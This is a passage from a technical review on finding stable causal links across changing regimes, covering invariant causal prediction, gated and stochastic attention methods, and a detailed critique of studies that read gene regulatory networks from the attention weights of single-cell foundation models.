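Bootstrap samples and repeated training runs all use data from one process, so they preserve every correlation that the process creates, including misleading ones. In the chain where *A* drives *B* and *B* drives *C*, regressing *B* on *C* gives a slope of about 0.67 in every large sample, so stability selection would keep the edge from *C* to *B* even though *C* has no effect on *B*.

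A change of regime alters part of the process. If the variance of *A* rises from 1 to 9, the slope of *B* on *C* moves from 0.67 to 0.91, while the slope of *B* on *A* stays at 1. The equation that produces *B* from *A* does not change, but the slope on *C* also depends on how much *B* varies. A change of regime can therefore show that a link is unstable even if it survives any amount of resampling.

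### Frozen models and refitted models

Researchers can freeze a trained model and give it data from a new regime, or train a new model in each regime and compare the edges.

A frozen model that stores its edges, such as Graph WaveNet, has the same edge table in every regime, so only its errors are informative. If a frozen model forecasts *B* as two thirds of *C*, its mean squared error rises from 0.67 to 1.56 when the variance of *A* rises to 9. A model that forecasts *B* from *A* has an error of 1 in both regimes. Attention weights can change in a frozen model because they depend on the input, but a change is not necessarily a fault. For example, if the new regime has longer sentences, the model has to spread its weights over more words.

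When a model is refitted in a new regime, its edges can change, as the slope on *C* does. But retraining a neural network can also produce differences when the regime stays the same, like those among the 40 bracket-matching networks. Researchers therefore need several training runs per regime, and they can attribute a difference between regimes to the regime change only if it exceeds the differences between runs within a regime.

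### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding the direct causes of a target variable *Y*. It needs data from at least two regimes and a list of candidate predictors. The main assumption is that one equation holds in every regime *e*:

$$Y^e=\mu+\sum_{k\in S^*}\gamma_k X^e_k+\varepsilon^e$$

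Here *S*\* is the set of direct causes. The constant μ, the coefficients $\gamma_k$ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in all regimes, and the noise is independent of the causes. The distribution of the predictors can change in any way. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether the regression of *Y* on that set has the same coefficients and the same error variance in all regimes.
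2. Reject the sets that fail the test at a significance level α, and accept the rest.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every accepted set.

Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. One fits the regression to all regimes but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining regime are larger than chance would explain. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between regimes.

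The table applies the procedure to the chain, with *B* as the target. "Error" is the variance that the best fit leaves unexplained.

| Predictors of *B* | Original regime | Variance of *A* raised to 9 | Noise variance in *C* raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error 2 | Error 10 | Error 2 |
| *A* | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1 |
| *C* | Weight 0.67, error 0.67 | Weight 0.91, error 0.91 | Weight 0.33, error 1.33 |
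| *A* and *C* | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2, error 0.8 |

Suppose a researcher has only the first two regimes. The empty set fails because the variance of *B* rises from 2 to 10, and *C* alone fails because its weight changes. Two sets pass, *A* alone and *A* with *C*.

In a model that receives both inputs, the weight on the edge from *C* therefore doesn't change when the variance of *A* changes, even though *C* is an effect of *B*. The best weights for *A* and *C* depend on how closely *B* follows *A* and how closely *C* follows *B*, and the variance of *A* affects neither. No change upstream of *B* that preserves these two relationships would reveal that the edge runs from effect to cause. Extra noise in *C* does reveal it, because *C* becomes a less reliable measure of *B* and its weight falls to 0.2.

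Invariant causal prediction gives the right answer without the noisier *C*. It accepts the sets {*A*} and {*A*, *C*}, then keeps only *A*, the one variable in both. This last step is essential because a researcher who only looked for stable edges in the largest model would keep *C*.

Changing *C* alone would not be enough to find the cause. With only the original regime and the one with the noisier *C*, the empty set would pass as well as *A*, because the variance of *B* is 2 in both regimes. The two sets have no variable in common, so the procedure would return no variables. As Peters and colleagues point out, disturbing an effect of the target only rules out that effect as a cause.

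### The guarantee and its assumptions

The variables that the procedure reports, $\hat S$, satisfy

$$P\left(\hat S\subseteq S^*\right)\ge 1-\alpha$$

With α = 0.05, the procedure names a false cause at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test accepts the true set *S*\*, the variables common to all accepted sets lie within *S*\*, so a false cause can appear only if the test wrongly rejects *S*\*. This happens with probability at most α. The researcher does not have to correct for the number of tests, even though twenty predictors form more than a million sets, because the error bound depends only on the test of *S*\*.

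The procedure may find no causes even when the guarantee holds. With data from a single regime there is nothing to compare, so the empty set nearly always passes and the output is empty. With unlimited data, adding regimes can enlarge the set of causes the method identifies but never shrink it.

Peters and colleagues tested invariant causal prediction on 1,000 simulated data sets from each of 100 kinds of linear system. It kept the rate of false causes at the intended 5%, while the rates of the other methods reached 40% or more. But because it is cautious, it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM was best in 54.

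The guarantee holds only if the change of regime does not change the target's equation. The standard version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes, and that all relations are linear. The researcher does not need to know which variables the new regime affected. Unlike the gradient-energy theorem, the guarantee does not require the data to be faithful to the graph.

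If an assumption fails, the procedure often rejects every set and reports no cause, but it can also report a false one. In the earlier example, commuters fill a junction first and the outlying roads later. Suppose nobody records how many leave home, and traffic at the junction matches the number of departures exactly. Later traffic on the outlying roads then equals junction traffic plus noise. This equation stays the same during school holidays, when the number of departures varies less, so the procedure would report the junction as a cause even though the commuters cause both. If the junction also had random traffic of its own, the slope would change between regimes and the procedure would reject the link. An invariant relation is therefore good evidence of causation only if the regime did not act on a hidden common cause.

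The method also needs much more computation as predictors are added, because the number of sets to test doubles with each one. For a study of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first selected ten candidates for each target and then tested sets of up to three. An attention map could supply such a shortlist, but the guarantee would then hold only if the shortlist almost always contained every direct cause. Attention maps that recover known links at a rate close to chance do not meet this condition. The procedure also tests relations in the data, so its results do not show which inputs a trained network uses.

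### A link that exists in only one regime

A method that requires the same relation in every regime can also discard real links. Outdoor temperature affects the temperature of a room while a window is open, but much less when it is closed. If the slope is 1 with the window open and 0 with it closed, the equation for the target, room temperature, changes between regimes. Invariant causal prediction then rejects outdoor temperature as a predictor, even though the link is real while the window is open.

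Peters and colleagues suggest a remedy for cases where such changes are rare. The researcher assumes that the target's equation changed in at most *V* regimes and accepts a set if its relation to the target holds in all the others. With ten regimes and *V* = 1, the method would still keep the link if the window were closed in one regime. With two regimes the remedy fails, because leaving out either one leaves only one regime, with nothing to compare it to.

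A model that learns one graph from all the data tends to make the opposite error, reporting a temporary link as if it were permanent. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, tested this with a forecasting transformer that turns each variable's history into one token. The model learns a gate between 0 and 1 for every pair of variables, and the same table of gates applies to all layers and heads. Leaving out a small constant, the attention weight is

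$$w_{ij}=\frac{\hat A_{ij}\,\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \hat A_{im}\,\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $\hat A_{ij}$ is the gate from variable *j* to variable *i*. If two sources have equal scores but gates of 1 and 0.25, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Training reduces the forecast error plus a penalty on the average gate, so a gate stays open only if it helps the forecast. After training, the gates are the learned edge strengths.

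Muhammad and colleagues can train the model on squared errors or on a likelihood that also accounts for each forecast's variance. On simulated data where the variables affected only each other's variance, the AUROC was 1.000 with the likelihood and 0.521 with squared errors.

The regime test used a simulated fixed graph, with one added edge that was active only in the second half of the series. The simulations used a linear system and Lorenz-96, a chaotic system that researchers often use as a test case.

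| System and training objective | Gate of the temporary edge | Average gate of permanent edges | AUROC, first half's graph | AUROC, second half's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared error | 0.277 | 0.291 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Linear, likelihood | 0.708 | 0.755 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Lorenz-96, squared error | 0.210 | 0.256 | 0.943 | 0.930 |
| Lorenz-96, likelihood | 0.709 | 0.748 | 0.993 | 0.980 |

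The temporary edge's gate value reached 82% to 95% of the average for permanent edges, so a gate's value does not indicate how much of the time a link is active. This makes sense because a gate only controls access, and the rest of the network can determine how much the source affects the forecast. By contrast, if the slope of a linear regression is 1 in one half of the data and 0 in the other, and the predictor varies equally in both, the slope for the pooled data is 0.5.

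Muhammad and colleagues conclude that the model outputs roughly the union of the two graphs, which they consider a safe error for screening. That is reasonable if the next step is to test each link, but not if someone reads the graph as a description of the system at any one time. The gradient-based graphs from forecasting transformers could similarly blur a temporary link, because they average scores over many predictions. If the regimes are known, the analyst could average within each one instead.

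The high AUROCs add little support, because the two graphs differ only by the temporary edge. In all four rows, the AUROC is slightly lower for the graph that contains this edge. If that graph has fewer present links than absent ones, some absent link must have had a higher gate than the temporary edge in at least one run per row. The average gate of absent links would have shown how clearly the model detected the temporary edge.

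### Finding links that depend on the regime

When the regimes are unknown, a method has to infer them as well as the links. Regime-PCMCI, which Elena Saggioro and colleagues published in 2020, alternates between the two tasks. It assigns time steps to regimes, uses the conditional-independence method PCMCI to build a graph for each regime, and then reassigns each time step to the regime whose model predicts it best.

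Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, identify two weaknesses in methods that start by reconstructing regimes for the whole system. One arises because links often change independently of each other. Ten links that can each be on or off allow up to 1,024 combinations, so a method that treats every combination as a separate regime has little data for each.

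The other weakness, assigning time steps to the wrong regime, gets worse with more data. Suppose *A* and *B* are independent in one regime, while in another *B* equals *A* plus noise, with all variances as in the original chain. If 2% of the time steps that a method assigns to the independent regime really belong to the other, *A* and *B* have a correlation of about 0.014 there. An independence test would usually miss this correlation with 1,000 time steps, where sampling error is about 0.03. With 100,000 time steps, sampling error falls to about 0.003, and the test would detect a link in a regime that has none. More data helps only if the assignment of time steps improves fast enough. Rabel and Runge found that it often does not, and that results on large data sets became substantially worse in their experiments.

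Their own framework tests for changes in each link without reconstructing the regimes first. An ordinary independence test has two outcomes, independent or dependent. Their test adds a third, in which the relation is present in some regimes and absent in others. As a crude illustration, one could split a series into blocks and calculate the correlation of *A* and *B* in each. A permanent link would give correlations around one value, such as 0.71, whereas a temporary one would give some near 0.71 and others near 0.

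Existing search algorithms such as PC, FCI and PCMCI then need almost no changes to use these results. They output a single graph that contains the links from all regimes and labels the links that change. In one example, the data cover a square grid of 10,000 points. One link exists only in the southern half and another only in the eastern half, so the grid has four regimes, but the graph needs only two labels to describe them. Mask2Cause would also aim to find all the links, but its graph would not mark which ones change between regimes.

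No algorithm can detect every possible kind of change from data alone, so researchers have to assume something about its form, for example that regimes last for a while. Rabel and Runge experiment mainly on linear relations without hidden common causes, and on systems where only the graph changes. In real systems, the strength of a link or the amount of noise often changes too.

### Removing unstable edges from a forecast

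An engineer may care less about the graph than about whether a forecast will work in a new setting. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) call an edge unstable if its strength, or the process that produces the variable it points to, can differ between settings. A forecast is stable if the distribution of the target given the chosen inputs is the same in every setting.

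One of their examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The edge from asthma to intensive care depends on hospital policy, so it is unstable. Using the model to decide whom to admit would be dangerous, because patients with asthma would not yet have received that care. If the records include intensive care, a model that holds it fixed no longer attributes the benefit of that care to asthma, and its predictions do not depend on the policy.

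Subbaswamy and colleagues prove the general rule that a forecast is stable if the process that generates the target is stable and no open path from the inputs to the target contains an unstable edge. A path is open if information can pass along it, given the variables the model uses.

Dropping an input or holding another one fixed can close an unstable path, but may also close useful ones. More precise methods use the causal graph. A simulated intervention removes all edges into one variable, and a counterfactual calculation can remove a single edge. Suppose a reading equals 2*X* plus a useful signal, and only the link between *X* and the target is unstable. Subtracting 2*X* removes the influence of *X* and keeps the signal. This requires knowing the graph and the strength of the edge, and the data are not always enough to determine them.

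The three-variable chain shows what stability costs. Suppose the goal is to forecast *B*, and the noise in *C* can change. A model that uses only *A* has an error of 1 in every setting. A frozen model that gives *A* and *C* weights of 0.5 has an error of

$$0.25+0.25\,v$$

where *v* is the noise variance in *C*. At the original value of 1, the error is 0.5, half that of the stable model. The two models are equally accurate at *v* = 3, and beyond that the stable model is better. At *v* = 9 the frozen model's error is 2.5. Which model to choose depends on how far the engineer expects *v* to move.

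Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with one unstable edge. They drew the edge's strength in new settings from a normal distribution around its training value. The unstable model did better on average as long as the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its worst case was always worse.

They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 17,379 weather records, treating each season as a setting. The full model used all the weather variables. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed, which an earlier method had selected as having a stable relation to rentals. In the season used for training, the median squared error was 37 for the full model and 41 for the stable one. In the other seasons, the full model was still better on average (51 against 58), but its errors varied more, with a range of 105 against 35.

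The selection excluded temperature, which surely affects how many people cycle. The effect of temperature may differ between seasons, since a rise of five degrees may attract more cyclists in spring than in a hot summer. The selected inputs are therefore not a list of causes. The method also chose them using data from all four seasons, but no data exist for a regime that nobody has observed yet.

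### Random attention and shifting motifs

Graph networks face the same problem when a part of the graph that is irrelevant to the label happens to accompany it in the training data. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, try to prevent this with data from a single regime. Their method, GSAT, calculates a probability *p* for every edge of the input graph. During training, it keeps each edge with that probability and otherwise drops it. The network minimises its classification error plus a penalty for each edge:

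$$p\log\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The analyst sets *r*, usually to 0.7. With *r* = 0.7, the penalty is 0 at *p* = 0.7 and rises to 0.36 at *p* = 1 and 1.20 at *p* = 0. An edge therefore approaches 1 only if keeping it reliably improves the classification enough to outweigh the penalty. Edges near 1 form the explanation. An irrelevant edge tends towards 0.7, not 0, so a value of 0.7 does not mean the edge is fairly important.

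Miao and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this objective can remove misleading correlations. Suppose each graph contains a part that determines the label, apart from independent noise, and that this part can be recovered from the label once the noise is known. Selecting exactly this part is then an optimal solution. The second condition is strong. For example, several different chemical groups can make a molecule soluble, so we cannot tell from the label "soluble" which group is present. The theorem also does not show that the solution is unique. If every training graph of a class had the same irrelevant part, selecting that part would be equally good, and we could tell the two apart only with data from another regime.

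Miao and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs in three classes. Each graph consists of a motif, such as a small house-shaped group of nodes, attached to a larger base. Only the motif determines the class, but in the training data each motif appears with a particular base with probability *b*. The test data pairs motifs and bases at random. With *b* = 0.9, a network that recognised only the base would be right 90% of the time on the training data and 33% on the test data.

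The table gives results for two standard graph networks, GIN and PNA. "Ordinary attention" uses *p* directly as the attention weight, without random dropping or the penalty. The AUROC compares the motif's edges with all others.

| Network | Test accuracy, *b* = 0.5 | Test accuracy, *b* = 0.9 | AUROC, *b* = 0.5 | AUROC, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 39.9% | 38.6% | n/a | n/a |
| GIN with GSAT | 52.7% | 44.2% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
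| PNA | 68.2% | 61.4% | n/a | n/a |
| PNA with ordinary attention | 56.5% | 45.8% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| PNA with GSAT | 68.7% | 57.0% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

GSAT clearly improved GIN. In a separate comparison that used another network at *b* = 0.9, GSAT reached 53.1%, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training and at most 39.9% for three methods designed to learn invariant relations. Its explanations also varied less between training runs. For PNA at *b* = 0.9, the standard deviation of the AUROC over ten runs was 0.02 with GSAT and 0.13 with ordinary attention.

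But for PNA, better explanations did not bring better predictions in the new regime. As *b* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, GSAT's AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, while its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, below the 61.4% of PNA without attention. This is possibly because the base's edges keep probabilities near 0.7, so the network still receives much of the misleading information. The AUROC measures only whether the motif's edges rank higher, not how much influence the other edges retain. An attention map can therefore highlight the right part of a graph while the prediction still depends on the wrong part. Testing the frozen network on new pairings of motif and base reveals this dependence.

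## A full test case, gene regulation read from attention

Cells regulate their genes by controlling how much RNA they make from each one. Much of this control comes from transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA near other genes and raise or lower those genes' activity. A gene regulatory network is a map with an arrow from each transcription factor to the genes it acts on.

Two transformers trained on single-cell measurements, scGPT and Geneformer, appear to offer such a map. They treat genes much as a language model treats words, so every attention weight belongs to a pair of genes. According to the review *Single-cell foundation models*, researchers can construct a putative gene network from these weights. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* describes both models as using attention to infer regulation. This is a claim about the world, because regulation means one gene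 acts on another.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a single-author preprint from February, tested the claim in 37 analyses. A journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), followed in July with extra controls and a narrower conclusion.

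### Models, known links and silenced genes

scGPT receives each gene together with its expression level, the amount of its RNA in the cell, and learns to fill in levels that are hidden. Geneformer receives only the order of the genes, from most to least expressed, and learns to fill in hidden genes. Most of the tests use a version of Geneformer with 316 million parameters and 18 layers of 18 heads. To score a pair of genes, Kendiukhov ran 2,000 cells through the model and averaged the pair's attention weight over the heads of one layer and then over the cells. He relied mainly on layer 13, which had matched known links best in a separate sample of 497 brain cells.

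The known links come from TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their targets compiled from published research. It lists 8,427 pairs and, for 58% of them, records whether the factor activates or represses its target. The list is far from complete, so some pairs counted as false in these tests may be real.

Gene-silencing experiments provide a second standard. Experimenters use CRISPR interference, which stops a cell from reading a chosen gene, to silence different genes in different cells. They then measure the RNA in each cell to see which other genes changed in activity. Because the experimenters cause the change themselves, the results are evidence of cause and effect. The main data set covers more than 640,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line, and 2,024 silenced genes. Kendiukhov calculated a separate AUROC for each silenced gene, counting the genes that changed in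 activity as its true links.

### Recovering known links

In the brain sample, Geneformer's attention averaged over all layers matched TRRUST with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while layer 13 alone reached 0.69. In K562 cells, the AUROC rose from 0.56 in the first layer to 0.75 in layer 15. Ranking gene pairs by the correlation between their expression levels gave an AUROC of 0.65. The best layers ranked known links higher than correlation did, although only 175 known links fell among the genes tested.

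Much of this success depends little on which genes are paired. Some transcription factors have many listed targets, so a score can do well by favouring those factors whatever the partner. When Kendiukhov shuffled the links but kept each gene's number of links, attention in layer 13 still had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with about 0.66 for the real links. Removing the part of the attention scores that he could predict from expression statistics lowered their AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54, while the same step lowered the AUROC for correlation only from 0.63 to 0.62.

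Yet attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST when Kendiukhov held each pair's correlation fixed, so it is not simply a copy of co-expression, the tendency of two genes to rise and fall together. This contradicts the preprint's title. In the supplement, Kendiukhov restates the claim, saying that attention contains some regulatory information but that this information is redundant with simple statistics about each gene. The journal version's title no longer mentions co-expression.

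The journal version also has better evidence that attention recovers some links. Kendiukhov ranked possible targets separately for each of nine transcription factors with at least four known targets, so a factor's number of targets could not raise the score. The average AUROC in layer 13 was 0.65, and all nine factors scored above 0.5. In RPE1, a retinal cell line, the average over 54 factors was only 0.56.

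The preprint also reports a robust signal for 7 of 18 transcription factors, but this result is harder to interpret. The supplement describes the underlying scores as attention in one place and as correlations in another, and 13 of the 18 factors had only one or two listed targets among the genes tested. Kendiukhov's blog post *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* cites the 7-of-18 result to argue that calling attention useless for regulation goes too far.

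### From a good ranking to a usable network

Biologists may not be able to use a network even when its AUROC is high. In one test of scGPT on kidney cells, the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells grew from 200 to 3,000. But TRRUST lists only 51 links among the 3.7 million possible pairs. Keeping the 100 strongest targets of each of the 1,930 genes gives 193,000 links, so at least 99.97% of them would be missing from TRRUST. Some of those may be real, but a laboratory could not check them all.

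The networks also became less stable with more data. For the smallest model, networks from different random seeds had a Jaccard index of 0.57 with 200 cells and 0.31 with 1,000. Kendiukhov suggests that larger samples contain more cell types, whose different patterns blur when averaged.

His remedy is to group similar cells, score the links within each group and keep the highest score for each link. Both versions of the study report that this improves the recovery of known links by a factor of up to 1.85. But the methods specify correlations within each group, not attention weights, and the supplement lists the same factor for simulated data. When Kendiukhov applied the idea to real attention weights, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.06, in layer 8, and layer 13 did not improve. The large gain is therefore not evidence about attention, though grouping cells may well help in some tissues.

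### Predicting the effects of silencing

For 280 silenced genes in K562 cells, Geneformer's attention in layer 13 predicted which other genes would change with an average AUROC of 0.704. Correlation calculated from the same 2,000 untreated cells did about as well, at 0.703, although Geneformer had been trained on 30 million cells. Attention in layer 15 reached 0.743 and outperformed correlation for 161 of the 280 silenced genes.

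An even simpler score, the variance of each gene's expression across untreated cells, beat both. Kendiukhov ranked genes by this variance and obtained an AUROC of 0.881. Ranking them by average expression gave about 0.84, and ranking them by the share of cells in which a gene goes undetected gave about 0.81. These three figures come from 151 silenced genes, but variance did just as well (0.887) in a later comparison with 269.

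Ranking genes by variance gives the same list whichever gene the experimenters silence, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. Kendiukhov attributes its predictive performance to highly variable and highly expressed genes being easier to detect as changed. An AUROC of 0.704 is not by itself moderate evidence of regulation, because a score can exceed it without using the identity of the silenced gene.

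### Adding attention to gene statistics

A weak score can still be useful if it contains information that a stronger one lacks. To test for this, Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression to 559,720 pairs, each a silenced gene and a second gene. The second gene had changed in 2.8% of the pairs. With only variance, average expression and the undetected share, the AUROC was 0.895. Adding attention lowered it by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. More flexible models and tests on genes left out of the fitting showed almost no gain either.

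He then matched each gene that had changed with unchanged genes that had similar values for the three statistics. Among the matched genes, the AUROC was 0.609 for attention and 0.574 for correlation. Adding attention to the gene statistics again made no difference.

These two findings are hard to reconcile. If matching had made the gene statistics uninformative, a model using only those statistics would perform at chance, and adding a score with an AUROC of 0.609 should improve it. The matching may have been incomplete. With five unchanged genes for every changed one, 16.7% of the matched pairs would be positive, but 26.5% were, or about 2.8 unchanged genes per changed one.

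Another possible reason is that 0.609 is an average over separate rankings, one for each silenced gene, whereas the regression pools all the pairs. Suppose one silenced gene has attention weights between 0.01 and 0.02 and another between 0.001 and 0.002. Both sets could rank the affected genes correctly, but a single coefficient for the pooled weights would mostly reflect the difference between the two silenced genes. Pooling could hide useful information in the unmatched regression too. Rescaling the weights separately for each silenced gene would test this.

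The journal version checks that the analysis can detect real links by applying it to simulated cells with a known network. Adding scores for pairs raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But Kendiukhov had rescaled the simulated genes so that variance was uninformative, which left no strong baseline for the pair scores to improve on. The simulation therefore shows that the analysis detects strong links under easy conditions, but not that it would detect weak ones in real cells, where gene statistics already reach an AUROC of 0.895.

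### Removing the "regulatory" heads

None of these tests shows whether Geneformer uses the heads that best match known regulation. To find out, Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well they recovered TRRUST links, removed some of them, and measured how well the remaining attention predicted the effects of silencing. The AUROC was 0.704 before any heads were removed, and the table gives some of the results after removal.

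| What he removed | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20 best-matching heads | 0.0003 |
| 50 best-matching heads | 0.0021 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward network in layer 8 | 0.0053 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones and that the relevant computation is spread across the network. The comparison is fragile, since removing 50 random heads had less effect than removing 20.

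A more serious problem is that some of the removals may have been unable to affect the score. The methods do not specify which layer the attention weights came from in this experiment, but the starting value of 0.704 equals the result for layer 13. If Kendiukhov used that layer, removing heads in layer 14 could not have changed the weights, because information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Removing the feed-forward network in layer 13 could not have changed them either, because it comes after that layer's attention. This would explain why several results equal the starting value exactly, while removing the feed-forward network in layer 8 has an effect.

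It could also explain the advantage of the random heads. The best matches with TRRUST tend to occur in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect layer 13. Of 20 heads drawn at random from the model, about 14 would come before that layer. So the exact zeros are not evidence of redundancy, and the small effects of the top-ranked heads are weak evidence at best.

Kendiukhov checked that his interventions changed the model internally. In one comparison, disrupting top-ranked heads shifted the model's final output 23 times as much as disrupting random heads did. But this does not show that the intervention could affect layer 13, because heads close to the output could easily have a large effect on it and none on an earlier layer.

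The journal version adds an experiment on scGPT. Removing the 20 best-matching heads lowered the AUROC for known links by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells. Removing 20 random heads lowered it by 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 on average, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05. Removing heads clearly lowers the AUROC here, but the results are too noisy to show whether removing the best-matching heads lowers it more than removing random ones.

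Both experiments measure how removing some heads affects a map built from attention, not how it affects the model's predictions about genes. A more direct test would remove one gene from the input and measure how the model's prediction for another changes, much as Zhidian Zhang and colleagues did with amino acids in proteins. That would show whether the model uses a link between the two genes, although that link might not exist in a cell.

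Kendiukhov also tried to account for the value vectors by scoring each pair of genes on how similar the outputs they receive from a head are. This score predicted silencing effects worse than raw attention did, with an AUROC of 0.587 in its best layer. Two genes can receive similar outputs because both attend to a third gene, so the score does not measure what one contributes to the other. Norm-based analysis, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, would measure that contribution more directly.

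### Other cells and experiments

Kendiukhov repeated the comparison in RPE1 cells, where attention had an AUROC of 0.748 and correlation 0.658. In a K562 data set that he labels as gene activation, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65. The headline figures use layer 13 for K562 but layer 15 for RPE1, which makes the two silencing experiments look more different than they are. The table gives the AUROC of attention minus that of correlation for the same layers.

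| Layer | K562, silencing | RPE1, silencing | K562, labelled activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.002 | +0.118 | −0.098 |
| 13 | +0.001 | +0.036 | −0.106 |
| 15 | +0.040 | +0.090 | n/a |

Attention's advantage in RPE1 cells remains in every row, but it depends on which genes the test includes. In a paired comparison of 418 silenced genes, attention scored 0.699 and correlation scored 0.723 when the test covered 3,309 genes. When it covered only the 2,000 most variable genes, attention scored 0.762 and correlation scored 0.593. Most of the reversal came from the fall in correlation's score.

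The advantage also disappears once gene statistics enter the model. In RPE1 cells, variance alone scored 0.866 and the three gene statistics together reached 0.942. Adding attention raised this by 0.0001. After matching, attention scored 0.568 and correlation 0.561. Kendiukhov reasonably concludes that attention beats correlation here largely because it is a better stand-in for the gene statistics.

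The activation result needs checking because Kendiukhov attributes the data to a 2016 study by Britt Adamson and colleagues, who used CRISPR interference, which silences genes. If the activation label is wrong, attention matched correlation in one K562 silencing data set and did clearly worse in another, and activation cannot explain the difference. He also tested T cells and neurons, but with only seven genes each, too few for a firm conclusion.

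### Is silencing a fair test of direct regulation?

Even a perfect map of direct regulation could predict the effects of silencing poorly. If factor *A* affects gene *C* only through factor *B*, silencing *A* still changes *C*, although the map correctly has no arrow from *A* to *C*. And if either of two factors can keep a gene active, silencing one may have no effect on the gene, even though the link between them is real. In the journal version, Kendiukhov therefore separates recovering known links from predicting the effects of silencing, and he limits his negative conclusion to the second task.

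The choice of silenced genes makes the mismatch worse. Only 14 of the 280 in the main K562 test were transcription factors. The other 266 can affect many genes through the cell's general condition, but they are not the regulators in a map of transcription factors and their targets. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether attention identifies those targets. It is a good test of whether attention helps predict the effects of silencing a gene, which is often what a biologist looking for a drug target wants to know.

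A fairer test of direct regulation would use many more transcription factors and require evidence, for each true link, both that the factor attaches to DNA near the gene and that silencing the factor changes the gene's activity. It would still need each gene's variance as a baseline. Kendiukhov has published his code and source data, so other researchers can repeat the ablations and read the score from a later layer.

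### Networks from other models and methods

Single-cell models may still yield useful gene networks, even though raw attention failed in these tests. *scPRINT* presents another model and reports that pretraining on 50 million cells allows robust predictions of gene networks. Kendiukhov did not test scPRINT, so his results do not refute this. His finding that attention adds nothing to silencing predictions would also be compatible with success in recovering known links.

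Other work looks beyond attention weights to the vectors that the models build for each gene. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* reports added information in these gene vectors. This is compatible with a negative result for attention, because the gene vectors also depend on the value vectors and feed-forward networks. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) averages such vectors over cells to get one vector per gene in each layer, then compares the results with TRRUST and other databases. However, the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which gene regulates the other.

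*Prediction of gene regulatory connections with joint single-cell foundation models* describes scRegNet, which combines gene vectors from models such as Geneformer with a graph network and trains a classifier to find missing links. This can help when biologists already know part of a network. But a classifier trained on known links can also learn which transcription factors have many listed targets. To show that the pretrained vectors help, scRegNet has to beat both the same classifier without them and a baseline that uses only each gene's number of known links.
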